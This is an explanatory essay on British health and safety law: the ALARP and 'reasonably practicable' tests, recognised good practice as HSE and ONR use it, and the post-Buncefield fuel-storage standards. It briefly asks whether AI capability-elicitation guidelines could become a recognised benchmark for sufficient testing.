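# Recognised good practice as the test of whether risks are ALARP, and whether AI capability elicitation guidelines could serve as one

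## What does the law ask for before good practice comes in?

Most health and safety law in Great Britain sets goals and leaves employers to choose the precautions. An employer must reduce the risks of its work "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Risk specialists more often speak of keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the national workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the two phrases mean essentially the same thing and need to be kept apart only in formal legal documents. HSE usually decides whether a risk is ALARP by asking whether the employer follows recognised good practice, meaning standards of risk control that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when properly applied. Because this is a shortcut that replaces the legal test, it is hard to understand without knowing what that test requires.

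### The general duties

The main duties come from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare while they are at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. This includes providing safe machinery and systems of work, handling and storing substances safely, training and supervising employees, and keeping the workplace safe. Section 3 covers people who are not employees but may be affected by the employer's work, such as customers, passers-by or the neighbours of a chemical plant. The employer must run its undertaking so as not to expose them to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. Self-employed people owe a similar duty if regulations list their kind of work.

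Whoever owes a duty of this kind is a duty-holder. On the railways, for example, the main duty-holders are the company that runs the track and the companies that run the trains. HSE shares enforcement with local authorities and specialist regulators, including the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). Because they apply the same Act, their guidance helps to show how the test works in practice. Some legal duties, such as keeping a radiation dose within a fixed limit, carry no such qualification, so the duty-holder has nothing to weigh.

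For HSE, a hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, and the risk is the likelihood that it will cause harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. The same water is a smaller risk in a locked building than in a busy station. The duty applies even if nobody has slipped. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors issued in October 2025, says that the mere possibility of harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable. But an accident does not prove that the duty-holder broke the law. HSE accepts that harm will sometimes follow from a risk that is ALARP, since only stopping the activity would remove the risk.

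### The test in Edwards v National Coal Board

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", and *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, notes how little clear case law there is to fill the gap. Regulators rely on Edwards v National Coal Board, a personal-injury claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave a precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be "insignificant" by comparison, and the burden of proving this is on the owner.

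This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under Edwards, the duty-holder must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's wording varies slightly. On *The law*, a page for the general public, HSE explains "reasonably practicable" as balancing the level of risk against the measures needed to control it. In its staff guide, HSE rejects a simple balance of costs and benefits, which is closer to the judgment.

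In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to prevent five employees from bruising their knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE concedes that there is no simple formula for making them.

Some rules limit which costs a duty-holder may count. ONR lets it include the direct cost of a measure and the profit lost during installation. If a power station was already going to shut down for maintenance, only the profit lost on the extra days counts. Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, and ONR holds small and large duty-holders to the same standard.

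### The tolerability framework

HSE also sorts risks by size, using a scheme it introduced for nuclear power stations and extended to other work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Unacceptable risks are too high for society to live with, whatever the benefits. Broadly acceptable risks are like those most people run daily, such as in crossing a road. Tolerable risks lie between the two, and people will put up with them for some benefit, provided someone assesses them properly and keeps them ALARP. ONR uses these categories to guide where inspectors spend their time and treats the legal duty separately. In its view, a risk can be ALARP and still unacceptable, or broadly acceptable but not yet reduced as far as the law requires. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, was stricter on the first point. It ruled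 out any claim that an intolerable risk was ALARP and called for action almost irrespective of cost.

### A worked example

Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That is 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 expected deaths a year. A safety measure that halved the chance for 20 years would avert 0.0005 expected deaths a year, or 0.01 over its life. At an assumed £2 million per death averted, the benefit is 0.01 × £2 million = £20,000. The measure costs £60,000, three times the benefit.

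Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs three times the value of its benefit. Under Edwards, the duty-holder has to decide whether that cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The duty-holder may leave the measure out if the threshold for gross disproportion is a factor of 2, but must install it if the threshold is 10.

No statute fixes the number. HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that it has found no authoritative guidance from the courts on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and it has no formula of its own. Regulators do have rules of thumb from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. ONR reports that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and around 10 where it is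 higher. These figures are guidance, not law. If we apply them to the example, the answer depends on who the ten people are. If they are workers, the measure is exactly at the limit. If they are neighbours of the plant, the duty-holder could omit the measure at the low-risk factor but would have to install it at the high-risk one. It is also uncertain how the factor should rise between those points. In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE mentioned an upper value of 10 and admitted that the way the factor changes with risk was still unclear.

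The round figure of £2 million is close to the official one. In HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, the average cost to society of a fatal injury at work is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. HSE calls the total an appraisal value and generally uses it in its own cost-benefit work. Across government, departments use a "value of a prevented fatality", which HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the official manual for appraising public spending, tells them to take from the Department for Transport's TAG data book. The Treasury stresses that this figure measures what society gains when a small risk of death becomes slightly smaller, and does not put a price on anyone's life.

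An analyst would also discount the benefits, because people generally prefer to have them sooner. As of February 2026, the Green Book sets the rate for effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, and HSE's effective rate is the same. The table shows how much the example's result changes under different assumptions, all with the full £60,000 spent at the start.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
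|---|---|---|
| Original example | £20,000 | 3.0 |
| HSE's £2,264,000 per death | £22,640 | 2.65 |
| HSE's value, discounted at 1.5% | about £19,400 | 3.1 |
| Original, but chance of explosion 1 in 1,000 | £200,000 | 0.3 |
| Original, but chance of explosion 1 in 100,000 | £2,000 | 30 |

Changing the value of a death averted or the discount rate has little effect on the result, although for workers it is enough to move the measure from one side of Locke's factor of 3 to the other. The chance of an explosion matters far more. If it is ten times higher than estimated, the measure pays for itself and the disproportion factor doesn't matter, but if it is ten times lower, the measure fails on every factor that regulators have suggested.

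### Why a regulator would want a benchmark

HSE warns that duty-holders are likely to have limited information on how often a rare accident will happen and how many people it might kill. It therefore expects them to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, especially when they are using the analysis to argue against a measure. The list of benefits is also uncertain. The example counts only deaths, but an explosion also injures people and may force an evacuation or leave land to clean up. HSE and ONR would count these consequences too, and each needs its own estimate.

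The work is also slow. Before comparing anything, the duty-holder has to list the measures it might take, find out what each would cost and estimate how each would change the risk. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE described full quantitative risk assessment as the best technique available for accidents that could kill many people, but also as time-consuming and technically demanding. It noted that operators of chemical sites had been reluctant to attempt it. Even when the analysis is done, neither HSE nor ONR accepts a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP argument. Much of the weighing is qualitative, and HSE accepts common sense and professional judgement for many decisions.

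People can judge the same risk differently. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) reviewed how railway companies make these decisions, drawing on meetings with 22 passenger and freight operators as well as manufacturers, consultants and others. Most duty-holders tested whether a measure was reasonably practicable before adopting it, but not consistently, even though the industry had a dedicated safety body and published guidance on the subject.

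A year later Godfrey and Hines (2026), two ORR directors, reported in a follow-up letter of the same title that Network Rail, which runs most of the track, had introduced a cost-benefit tool for responding to accident investigators' recommendations. It had used the tool for three of them. One, made after two trains collided near Salisbury, was to reconsider upgrading existing equipment that protects against trains passing signals at danger. Network Rail decided that the upgrade was not reasonably practicable. The other two concerned managing trees and plants beside the line. Network Rail found that the safety benefit outweighed the cost, so it did not need to consider whether the cost was grossly disproportionate. It used the tool only three times in most of a year, which suggests that even a large, well-advised duty-holder seldom goes through the full exercise.

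An inspector could hardly do this weighing for every ladder, guard rail and storage tank in the country. A benchmark lets the regulator do it once for a whole class of similar situations. The inspector can then compare the precautions on site with those HSE would normally expect, and the duty-holder can find out in advance what will probably be enough. HSE reports that it can decide the great majority of cases this way. The rest still need the detailed computation. According to HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*, its ALARP guidance is for unusual work, where good practice is not yet established, and for work that could end in disaster. Godfrey and Hines report that the rail regulator, ORR, is looking at how cost-benefit analysis might support its enforcement decisions when no established benchmark exists.

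### Capability elicitation

Testing advanced AI models is a newer activity, but it also requires people to decide how much effort is enough. Capability elicitation is work done to bring out what a trained model can do, by prompting it, giving it tools, building software around it or training it further. A first, simple test may miss some of a model's abilities, and if the tester stops too early, the test understates the risk. This failure is known as under-elicitation. In the terms of Edwards, it puts too little on the risk side of the scales, so a safety measure may look disproportionate when it is not. However, more testing takes money, time and trouble, and a tester can always try another prompt or tool. Some organisations have published guidelines on how to do this work. The question is whether such guidelines could become a recognised benchmark for sufficient testing, as good practice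 is for the control of workplace risks, and who would have the authority to recognise them.

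## What does HSE mean by good practice, and what does following it show?

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), written for its own inspectors, defines good practice as "those standards for controlling risk" that HSE has "judged and recognised" as enough to meet the law, provided the duty-holder applies them to "a particular relevant case in an appropriate manner". This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers whatever competent people in a trade do. HSE now treats the text as historical, but its newer pages give no other definition. ONR uses much the same idea under the name relevant good practice (RGP).

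### The definition in parts

A "standard" in this sense can be a code, a trade federation's guide or even an unwritten custom, if the custom is well defined and the industry has settled on it. But it has to be a standard for controlling risk, so a rule about guard rails fits more easily than a rule about how to measure something. ONR defines practice more broadly, to include methods of risk analysis as well as equipment, training programmes and maintenance schedules. Its guide for nuclear inspectors sets out a nine-step procedure for comparing design options, which inspectors may treat as RGP. The difference matters for capability elicitation because a testing guideline tells people how to find out what an AI model can do and does not itself make the model safer. ONR's wording already allows a method of analysis to count, but under HSE's wording someone would have to argue that measuring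 a risk is part of controlling it.

The words "judged and recognised" mean that an industry's guide, however good it is and however long the industry has followed it, is not good practice in HSE's sense until HSE has judged it to be. HSE says it reaches these judgements by discussing them with employers, trade unions, trade associations, suppliers, safety professionals and other government departments, aiming for consensus about what is ALARP. It also has criteria for the content, such as whether the practice takes account of costs and of the risk to individuals.

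The definition also refers to the law in general, not only to ALARP. HSE uses good practice to judge compliance with absolute duties and with duties to do what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable". Following a code that HSE recognises for one duty may therefore be no evidence of compliance with another. ONR tells its inspectors to be clear about which legal requirement they are applying the practice to. Besides ALARP, it mentions requirements for something to be "adequate" or "suitable and sufficient", and the latter is the usual standard for a risk assessment. A guideline on testing might suit that standard better than ALARP, since an assessment that relied on poor tests would hardly be sufficient.

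The remaining conditions are relevance and proper application. ONR calls the word "relevant" crucial. Inspectors have to consider the practice's origin and standing, the underlying legal requirement, the particulars of the site, and whether other laws conflict with it. A code for keeping a few gas cylinders behind a workshop does not settle how to run a depot that holds thousands. Proper application depends on what people do after adopting the practice. If a firm buys the guard specified in a standard but lets workers prop it open, the guard does not protect them. Once people have agreed what good practice is, HSE expects much of the discussion with duty-holders to be about whether it is relevant and how well they have implemented it.

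### Common practice and best practice

Suppose most workshops in a trade use a cutting machine with a removable guard, which workers often take off. Suppose also that HSE has recognised a standard that calls for an interlocked guard, so that opening the guard stops the machine. One wealthy manufacturer also fits sensors that stop the blade when a hand comes near. The removable guard is common practice, the interlocked guard is good practice, and the sensors are probably best practice.

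HSE's definition does not depend on how many firms follow a practice. A custom can become good practice, but only if it meets the same conditions as a written source. ONR has sometimes used looser language. Its February news item, *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026), describes RGP as methods, standards or approaches "widely accepted across the industry as being effective". Taken alone, that description would count the removable guard as good practice if the industry considered it effective. ONR's technical guide is stricter, defining "good" as good enough that using the practice will reduce the risk to ALARP. According to the news item, ONR is also holding workshops for inspectors and people from industry to clear up misunderstandings about RGP.

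HSE usually uses "best practice" to mean a standard of risk control above the legal minimum. ONR also places best practice beyond what the law requires and says that ONR should not normally consider it. Firms may go further for their own reasons, and HSE mentions social responsibility goals, a wish to be the best at everything, and agreements with staff. The higher standard is not necessarily reasonably practicable for everyone, so HSE tells its staff not to enforce it until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. The manufacturer with the sensors may even remove them and return to the standard that HSE accepts as ALARP.

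The law still requires a firm to adopt an effective measure that few others use, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE also says that people designing new plant can compare their work with the levels of safety that the best designs have achieved. For AI testing, HSE's reasoning would mean that one developer's unusually thorough programme does not set the standard for the others. A document with "best practice" in its title might describe either the legal minimum or something well above it.

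### What HSE expects and what it accepts

HSE words its position cautiously, and ONR's version differs a little.

| | HSE, 2003 | ONR, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of good practice | Expects it as a minimum | Treats it as the controls that typically make similar risks ALARP |
| If the duty-holder follows it | "May" accept it as sufficient | "Will accept" it if applied appropriately |
| If the protection is lower | Does not normally accept this | Does not usually accept this |
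| If the approach is different | Seeks assurance that the risks are no greater | May require evidence of equivalent risk reduction |

One of HSE's principles in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, repeated in its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, is that controls must at least implement authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". A duty-holder therefore cannot justify doing less by calculating that its own risk is unusually small. Similarly, ONR says duty-holders should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject RGP unless their alternative is demonstrably as good or better. The main exception is older plant. HSE expects new installations to meet current good practice, but existing ones only as far as the relevant law requires, since rebuilding them may not be reasonably practicable.

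HSE defines good practice as practice it has judged to satisfy the law, yet it says only that following it "may" be sufficient. This is partly because many standards deal with only some of the risks on a site. A code for pressure vessels, for example, doesn't cover the lorries in the yard. HSE accordingly says that good practice may demonstrate "part or whole" of the weighing of risk against sacrifice. A site can also fall partly outside the scope of the practice, which worries HSE most where one accident could harm many people. HSE is more encouraging about simpler cases, such as firms that design, make, import or supply equipment for use at work, for which recognised standards provide a realistic way of meeting their general duties.

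A duty-holder can use a quite different method of its own if it satisfies HSE that the result is at least as safe. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, takes a similar approach. Inspectors should consider an unusual safety case on its merits and make sure that it achieves equivalent safety, and they can advise the duty-holder to discuss its method early to avoid wasted effort. A duty-holder that uses its own method has to do some of the work that following good practice would have saved, because it must assess the risk under its method and compare it with the risk under the usual one, although it need not put a monetary value on either.

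### Why following it can replace the weighing

*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn HSE circular for inspectors of major hazards, explains the reasoning behind the shortcut. Where good practice fully meets the ALARP requirement, the duty-holder no longer has to take explicit account of individual risk, cost, technical feasibility and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because the people who established the practice will have considered them. HSE added in brackets that this removes the need "but not the legal duty". The duty-holder must still do everything the 1974 Act requires, but can rely on a calculation that someone else has made.

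HSE does not set this out as a formal argument. To get from "this site follows good practice" to "the risk at this site is ALARP", however, one needs four premises:

1. The people who established the practice weighed the risk against the sacrifice, and did it well.
2. This site resembles the ones they had in mind.
3. The duty-holder applies the practice properly.
4. Nothing has changed since then that would alter the result.

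The earlier worked example can show what happens when one of them is false. In that example, halving the chance of an explosion at a plant brought a benefit of £20,000. Suppose the ten people at risk are workers and the measure now costs £80,000, four times the benefit. An industry group does this sum for all plants of the type, applies Locke's factor of 3 for risks to workers, and leaves the measure out of its code. HSE recognises the code, so a plant that follows it no longer has to repeat the sum.

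The group's calculation may be wrong. If explosions are twice as likely as the group believed, the benefit is £40,000, the cost is only twice that, and the measure belongs in the code. Such a mistake is worse than an error in one firm's assessment, because it affects every plant that relies on the code. HSE tells duty-holders to consider whether the good practice is adequate, but a small firm will seldom know enough to catch something that the industry's specialists missed. Whether such mistakes are caught therefore depends largely on how carefully HSE examines a practice before recognising it.

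The code may also be sound for most plants but wrong for this one. With forty workers in range of the blast instead of ten, the benefit rises to £80,000, which equals the cost. A plant of that size could follow the code fully and still lack a measure that the law requires. HSE had met this problem in practice, and warned in its circular on major hazards that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. An operator that followed such guidance could show much less about the safety of people living nearby than about the safety of its workers.

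Poor application is a simpler failure. The group assumed in its figures that the measures in the code work. Suppose the code calls for a relief valve, which opens before the pressure becomes dangerous. If nobody at the plant tests the valve, it may stick, and the chance of an explosion is then higher than the group assumed, perhaps much higher. The code is sound and fits the plant, but the plant is not really following it. An inspector can discover this by looking at the valve and its test records, without calculating costs and benefits.

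Finally, good practice can go out of date. If the price of the measure falls to £40,000, its cost is twice the benefit, which is below the factor of 3, so the plant should install it even though the code still omits it. New knowledge about the hazard can have the same effect. HSE's circular therefore required the duty-holder to show that the practice was up to date as well as relevant.

If a premise is false, the plant may still be safe enough, but the duty-holder needs a fresh assessment to show it and can no longer rely on someone else having checked. Different people are responsible for supporting different premises. By recognising a practice, HSE vouches for the original weighing. The duty-holder has to show that the practice fits the site and is current, and the inspector can check how well the firm applies it. If no regulator has judged a guideline, anyone who relies on it must also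 defend the original weighing, which is most of the work that following good practice was meant to save.

### Policy and law

ONR says in its October 2025 guide that RGP is a "regulatory policy concept" with "no legal basis", and that legislation does not refer to it. A duty-holder has no legal obligation to apply RGP to a particular situation and may do something else, as long as it reduces the risk to ALARP. The regulator's opinion of what counts as RGP will probably persuade a court, but the court makes the final decision.

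This is slightly overstated if taken literally, because Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs) are also a source of good practice, and the 1974 Act gives them a special status in criminal proceedings. For other sources of good practice, the statement usefully corrects HSE's older wording. When HSE says that it "expects" good practice as a minimum, it is telling inspectors what to look for, not adding a duty to the Act.

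HSE's policy can lead it to reject a method that the law might allow. Suppose that good practice would leave each of 50 workers with a 2 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. The firm's own method leaves each with a 3 in 100,000 chance but saves £1 million over 20 years. Over that period, the extra risk amounts to 50 × 1/100,000 × 20 = 0.01 expected deaths, or £20,000 at £2 million per death. HSE would not normally accept the firm's method, because the risk is greater than under good practice. Under Edwards, however, the firm could argue that the £1 million cost of following good practice is grossly disproportionate, since it is 50 times the safety benefit.

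HSE replies to this in its circular on major hazards, where it held that the ALARP requirement rules out a less protective option, even if it is significantly cheaper. That is right if the safer option is reasonably practicable at the site, but the firm in the example disputes that it is. A gap as wide as 50 to 1 would also suggest that the practice was never meant for such a site, in which case it is not relevant good practice. HSE says only that it does not "normally" accept a lower standard, which leaves room for a case like this. The firm would have to prove its figures, though, and most firms would probably find it easier to follow the practice.

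Because good practice is a matter of policy, a regulator can recognise a new standard, or later stop recognising it, without Parliament passing a law. But the policy depends on an underlying legal duty. If no law required AI developers to reduce a risk or assess it adequately, following a testing guideline that a regulator had praised would not show compliance with any legal duty.

### Which of these texts are current

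Most of the HSE wording quoted here is historical. In a notice dated 30 June, HSE (2025) said that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, published in 2001 and slightly updated in 2003. It referred readers to the National Archives for the old guidelines and for *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The 2003 definition and the "at a glance" guide are part of that older material. HSE has also marked the two circulars on major hazards as withdrawn. They are still good evidence of how HSE reasoned, but they are not its current instructions.

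In the same notice, HSE said that it was turning the tolerability framework into web pages and had "no intent to change the principles". On an undated page about its regulatory approach, which gives conviction figures for 2024/25, HSE says that the framework and its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. It adds that the framework is not guidance for duty-holders, and refers anyone who wants to know how inspectors judge compliance to its Enforcement Policy Statement. These assurances about the framework do not expressly cover the definition of good practice or the rule that following it may be sufficient, both of which come from the guidelines under review. HSE could therefore reword either of them without contradicting its assurances.

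The nuclear texts are newer, and some are still changing. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* sets out nine principles for applying ALARP and a similar environmental test, "best available techniques" (BAT). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero developed it with regulators and the industry. ONR reported in February 2026 that the principles encourage the use of RGP and earlier decisions to avoid unnecessary first-principles analysis. In July, ONR (2026) began consulting on its new safety assessment principles, which it aims to publish by the end of the year. It also intends to update its risk framework once a government panel has reported on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable.

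ONR is a little more guarded about the status of the draft principles. It calls most of them a source of "potential good practice", provided they are relevant, whereas its October 2025 guide says that the existing principles represent RGP. That guide remains in force, and ONR does not plan to review it until January 2029. It is the fullest current account of good practice among these texts, although ONR wrote it mainly for nuclear sites.

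## How does a code, standard or industry guide become recognised good practice?

A document can become good practice in several ways, but only an Approved Code of Practice (ACOP) goes through a procedure set out in an Act of Parliament. The regulator judges whether to recognise other documents, usually after discussion with the people who will have to follow them.

### The sources in order of weight

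ONR ranks the sources of good practice by their significance and the weight they would probably carry in court. ACOPs come first, then regulators' published guidance, then other written sources, and finally unwritten practice. The other written sources include guidance from government departments, standards from national and international bodies, and guides from industry associations and professional institutes. In a similar list, HSE counts ACOPs and its own guidance as already recognised, but says only that other written sources, such as British Standards and trade federations' guides, "may be recognised".

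An ACOP gives practical advice on how to comply with particular legal duties. Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE can write a code itself, or approve all or part of one that somebody else has issued or plans to issue. The procedure is as follows:

1. HSE forms the opinion that the code is suitable as practical guidance on the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act, on health and safety regulations, or on certain older laws.
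2. It consults any government department or other body that it considers appropriate, and any others that the Secretary of State has directed it to consult.
3. It asks for the Secretary of State's consent, without which it cannot approve the code.
4. It issues a written notice that identifies the code, the date on which approval takes effect and the legal provisions that the code covers.

A trade body can draft a code and offer it to HSE, but section 16 does not oblige HSE to consider it. The section also does not name employers or trade unions as consultees, so HSE has much freedom in choosing whom to consult. Ministers make the final decision, perhaps because an ACOP has a special status in criminal trials that other good practice lacks. ONR's codes have a similar status under the Energy Act 2013.

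Regulators can publish ordinary guidance without going through section 16. HSE's staff guide tells policy makers to ensure, as far as possible, that the controls they propose will reduce risks to ALARP, which helps to explain why HSE treats its own guidance as good practice. Some of this guidance is closely tied to inspection. Sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, written for operators of these sites, explains that the regulator publishes a guide for each of its priority inspection topics, setting out the standard of compliance the law requires and how inspectors will rate each site.

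Technical standards come from bodies such as BSI in Britain, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) internationally. ONR recognises the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards as relevant good practice for nuclear safety. ONR discourages duty-holders from combining parts of different standards if a single authoritative one covers the whole subject. A duty-holder who takes the easiest parts of several standards could end up with less protection than any one of them would give.

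Trade and professional bodies also write guides, and HSE's list includes sports governing bodies. Regulators sometimes help draft them. *Petroleum storage guidance*, which covers sites that sell petrol, came from a group that included the retail petrol industry, the local authorities that enforce petroleum law and the Environment Agency, with technical support from HSE. The group wanted consistent enforcement across the country. If an industry guide differs from ONR's own view of good practice, ONR tells its staff to record the difference in ONR guidance where possible and to try to align the two.

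Unwritten practice understandably ranks last, because a duty-holder who relies on it must first prove what the practice is and that the sector follows it.

### How HSE decides

Apart from ACOPs, HSE looks for consensus among the groups it consults, which can supply different parts of the evidence. Employers know what a measure would cost them, suppliers know what their equipment can do, and unions can say whether people on a night shift would really follow a procedure. But agreement is not sufficient, because HSE must also be satisfied that the practice is "correctly formulated". Its criteria are that the practice:

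- takes account, where relevant, of the risk to individuals, the risk of a single event harming many people, and public concern about the hazard;
- takes account of the sacrifice and the benefits, whether the measures are technically feasible and how well they control the risk;
- relies as much as possible on removing hazards, avoiding risk and controlling it at source with physical engineering, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment;
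- states clearly what it covers and when it is relevant; and
- can be specified clearly, either in writing or as a well-defined practice that the sector has established.

Under the preference for engineering, a valve that closes automatically when a petrol tank is nearly full ranks above an instruction to watch the gauge. The criteria leave HSE a lot of discretion. For example, HSE has to consider how well the measures work, but the criteria set no standard of evidence for this. They also do not specify how much disagreement is compatible with consensus.

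The criteria also help explain why HSE's staff guide calls it a fallacy that a high standard is ALARP merely because a few employers have adopted it. Its adoption shows that the measure is feasible, at least for those employers, but not that its cost would be proportionate for the rest of the sector. The warning applies to policy as well as to individual inspections.

### The fuel-storage guidance after Buncefield

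On 11 December 2005, explosions and a fire destroyed most of the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that more than 40 people were injured, nobody died, and five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. A petrol tank had overflowed and produced a large cloud of vapour, which ignited. UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (2008) calls this very unusual, since most overfilled tanks only spill liquid into the bund, the walled area around them.

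The COMAH Competent Authority's draft standard, *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008), reported that depots' tank protection before the explosion had ranged from fully automatic systems, independent of the tank's gauge, to simple manual ones. By HSE's reasoning about high-standard firms, the use of automatic systems at some depots did not make them a legal minimum for all, and someone still had to evaluate them for the whole sector.

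#### Who wrote it

HSE and the environment agencies for England and Wales and for Scotland jointly enforce COMAH as the "competent authority". HSE's plan for early 2006 began with meeting trade associations to identify the issues that depots should review and make sure that they had relevant good practice in place. In June the regulators and the industry set up the Buncefield Standards Task Group. The three regulators and the trade associations for petroleum companies, tank storage firms and onshore pipeline operators jointly issued the group's final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, in July 2007. According to HSE, the work drew on around 70 experts.

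The task group had planned to write a guide to existing standards. It did this for many topics, but wrote new guidance where nothing authoritative existed. Some of its recommendations covered what depots should already have been doing. For example, it said that bunds able to hold at least 110% of the contents of their largest tank should already be in place as good practice.

The Process Safety Leadership Group took over in September 2007, and the Chemical Industries Association and the Trades Union Congress joined the work. Tony Traynor, operations director of Ineos Refining, chaired the group. The group sought members from industry, the unions and the regulators for its working party on human error and communication, and specified that the industry members should have recent relevant experience.

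The Process Safety Leadership Group published its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), exactly four years after the explosion. In the foreword, Traynor described industry and regulators as "aligned, but not joined", and accepted that the regulator must always be able to impose change on its own. People living near depots had no representative of their own in the group, although the explosion had damaged homes. Traynor regarded the regulators as representing society. This arrangement gave the group plenty of technical knowledge, but made the neighbours' interests depend on how firmly the regulators argued for them.

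#### What it specified on overfilling

The overfill rules apply to upright, cylindrical, above-ground petrol tanks, like those at Buncefield, with walls more than 5 metres high and a filling rate of more than 100 cubic metres an hour. Each tank needs a "high integrity" system to prevent overfilling. The system should be physically and electrically separate from the ordinary gauge, so that a fault in the gauge cannot disable it too. It must also reach at least safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the lowest of four grades of reliability. A SIL 1 system fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it has to act.

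For example, suppose a depot fills a tank 100 times a year. *Process Safety Leadership Group – Other Products in Scope*, published later by the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industry Forum (CDOIF), a joint body of industry, unions and regulators, suggests assuming that a competent operator doing a routine task fails to stop one transfer in 1,000. That gives 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 failures a year, or one every ten years. If nothing else stops the flow, a SIL 1 system reduces this to one overflow every 100 to 1,000 years. For an unfamiliar task without a detailed procedure, the suggested error rate is one in 100, which makes overflows ten times as frequent. The calculation leaves out other causes of overflow, such as a faulty valve.

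This kind of calculation is a basic form of layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. The task group had proposed the method to decide how reliable each depot's system needed to be. The regulators reviewed a sample of the results and found "fundamental errors". Some analysts had been too optimistic about human error or had counted the benefit of the same person's work twice. In the example, an analyst might reduce the estimate tenfold by assuming that the operator would notice nine out of ten overfills in time. But an operator who missed the end of a transfer because they had left the control room would miss the warning too.

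The COMAH Competent Authority said it might therefore question whether these assessments showed that the risks were ALARP. In the same draft, it proposed SIL 1 as a minimum, because a less reliable system was unlikely to count as "high integrity". It also wanted the system to be fully automatic, so that one human error could not defeat both the normal controls and the backup. With a fixed minimum, a depot cannot use an optimistic estimate to justify having no reliable protection. Each depot still had to do a risk assessment to see whether it needed more than SIL 1.

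The Process Safety Leadership Group also explained how to set the levels at which alarms sound and the flow stops. The gap between the last alarm and the point of overflow must allow for the fastest filling rate and the time needed to reach the tank and close a valve. In a tank 20 metres across, for instance, petrol arriving at 600 cubic metres an hour raises the level by about 1.9 metres an hour. If stopping the flow takes 15 minutes, the alarm must sound when the petrol is still almost half a metre below the point of overflow.

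Automatic shutdown was harder to agree on. Closing a valve quickly on a fast-flowing pipeline can send a pressure surge back along it, which may be a greater risk than overfilling. The regulators' 2008 draft would have excused existing sites with this problem until someone found a practical solution, then given them three years to install it. The final report kept fully automatic protection as the benchmark but said the system should "preferably" be automatic. If an automatic system at an existing tank would create more serious risks elsewhere, the operator could use other measures, provided it robustly demonstrated that they achieved an equivalent result. An operator could also include a person in the system, although the group thought this unlikely to be acceptable above SIL 1. The pressure problem probably explains most of this flexibility, but firms also had a financial interest in it.

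On the whole, the overfill rules fit HSE's criteria well. They define their scope in measurable terms, put engineering measures ahead of human vigilance and allow for cases where the usual solution is not feasible. Their treatment of cost is less clear, because the group left much of the weighing of costs to each site's ALARP assessment.

#### How long it took

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board ran an independent inquiry alongside the standards work, but the task group had decided not to wait for it. In March 2007, the Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* set out 25 changes, including high-integrity automatic protection against overfilling.

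| Date | Step | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Regulators send a safety alert to fuel depots and then inspect more than 100 of them | 2 months |
| June 2006 | Regulators set up the task group | 6 months |
| October 2006 | Task group publishes its first recommendations | 10 months |
| July 2007 | Task group publishes its final report | 19 months |
| May 2008 | Regulators draft the overfill standard | 2 years 5 months |
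| December 2009 | Leadership group publishes its final report | 4 years |
| December 2011 | Date by which the 2008 draft expected existing sites to finish upgrading | 6 years |

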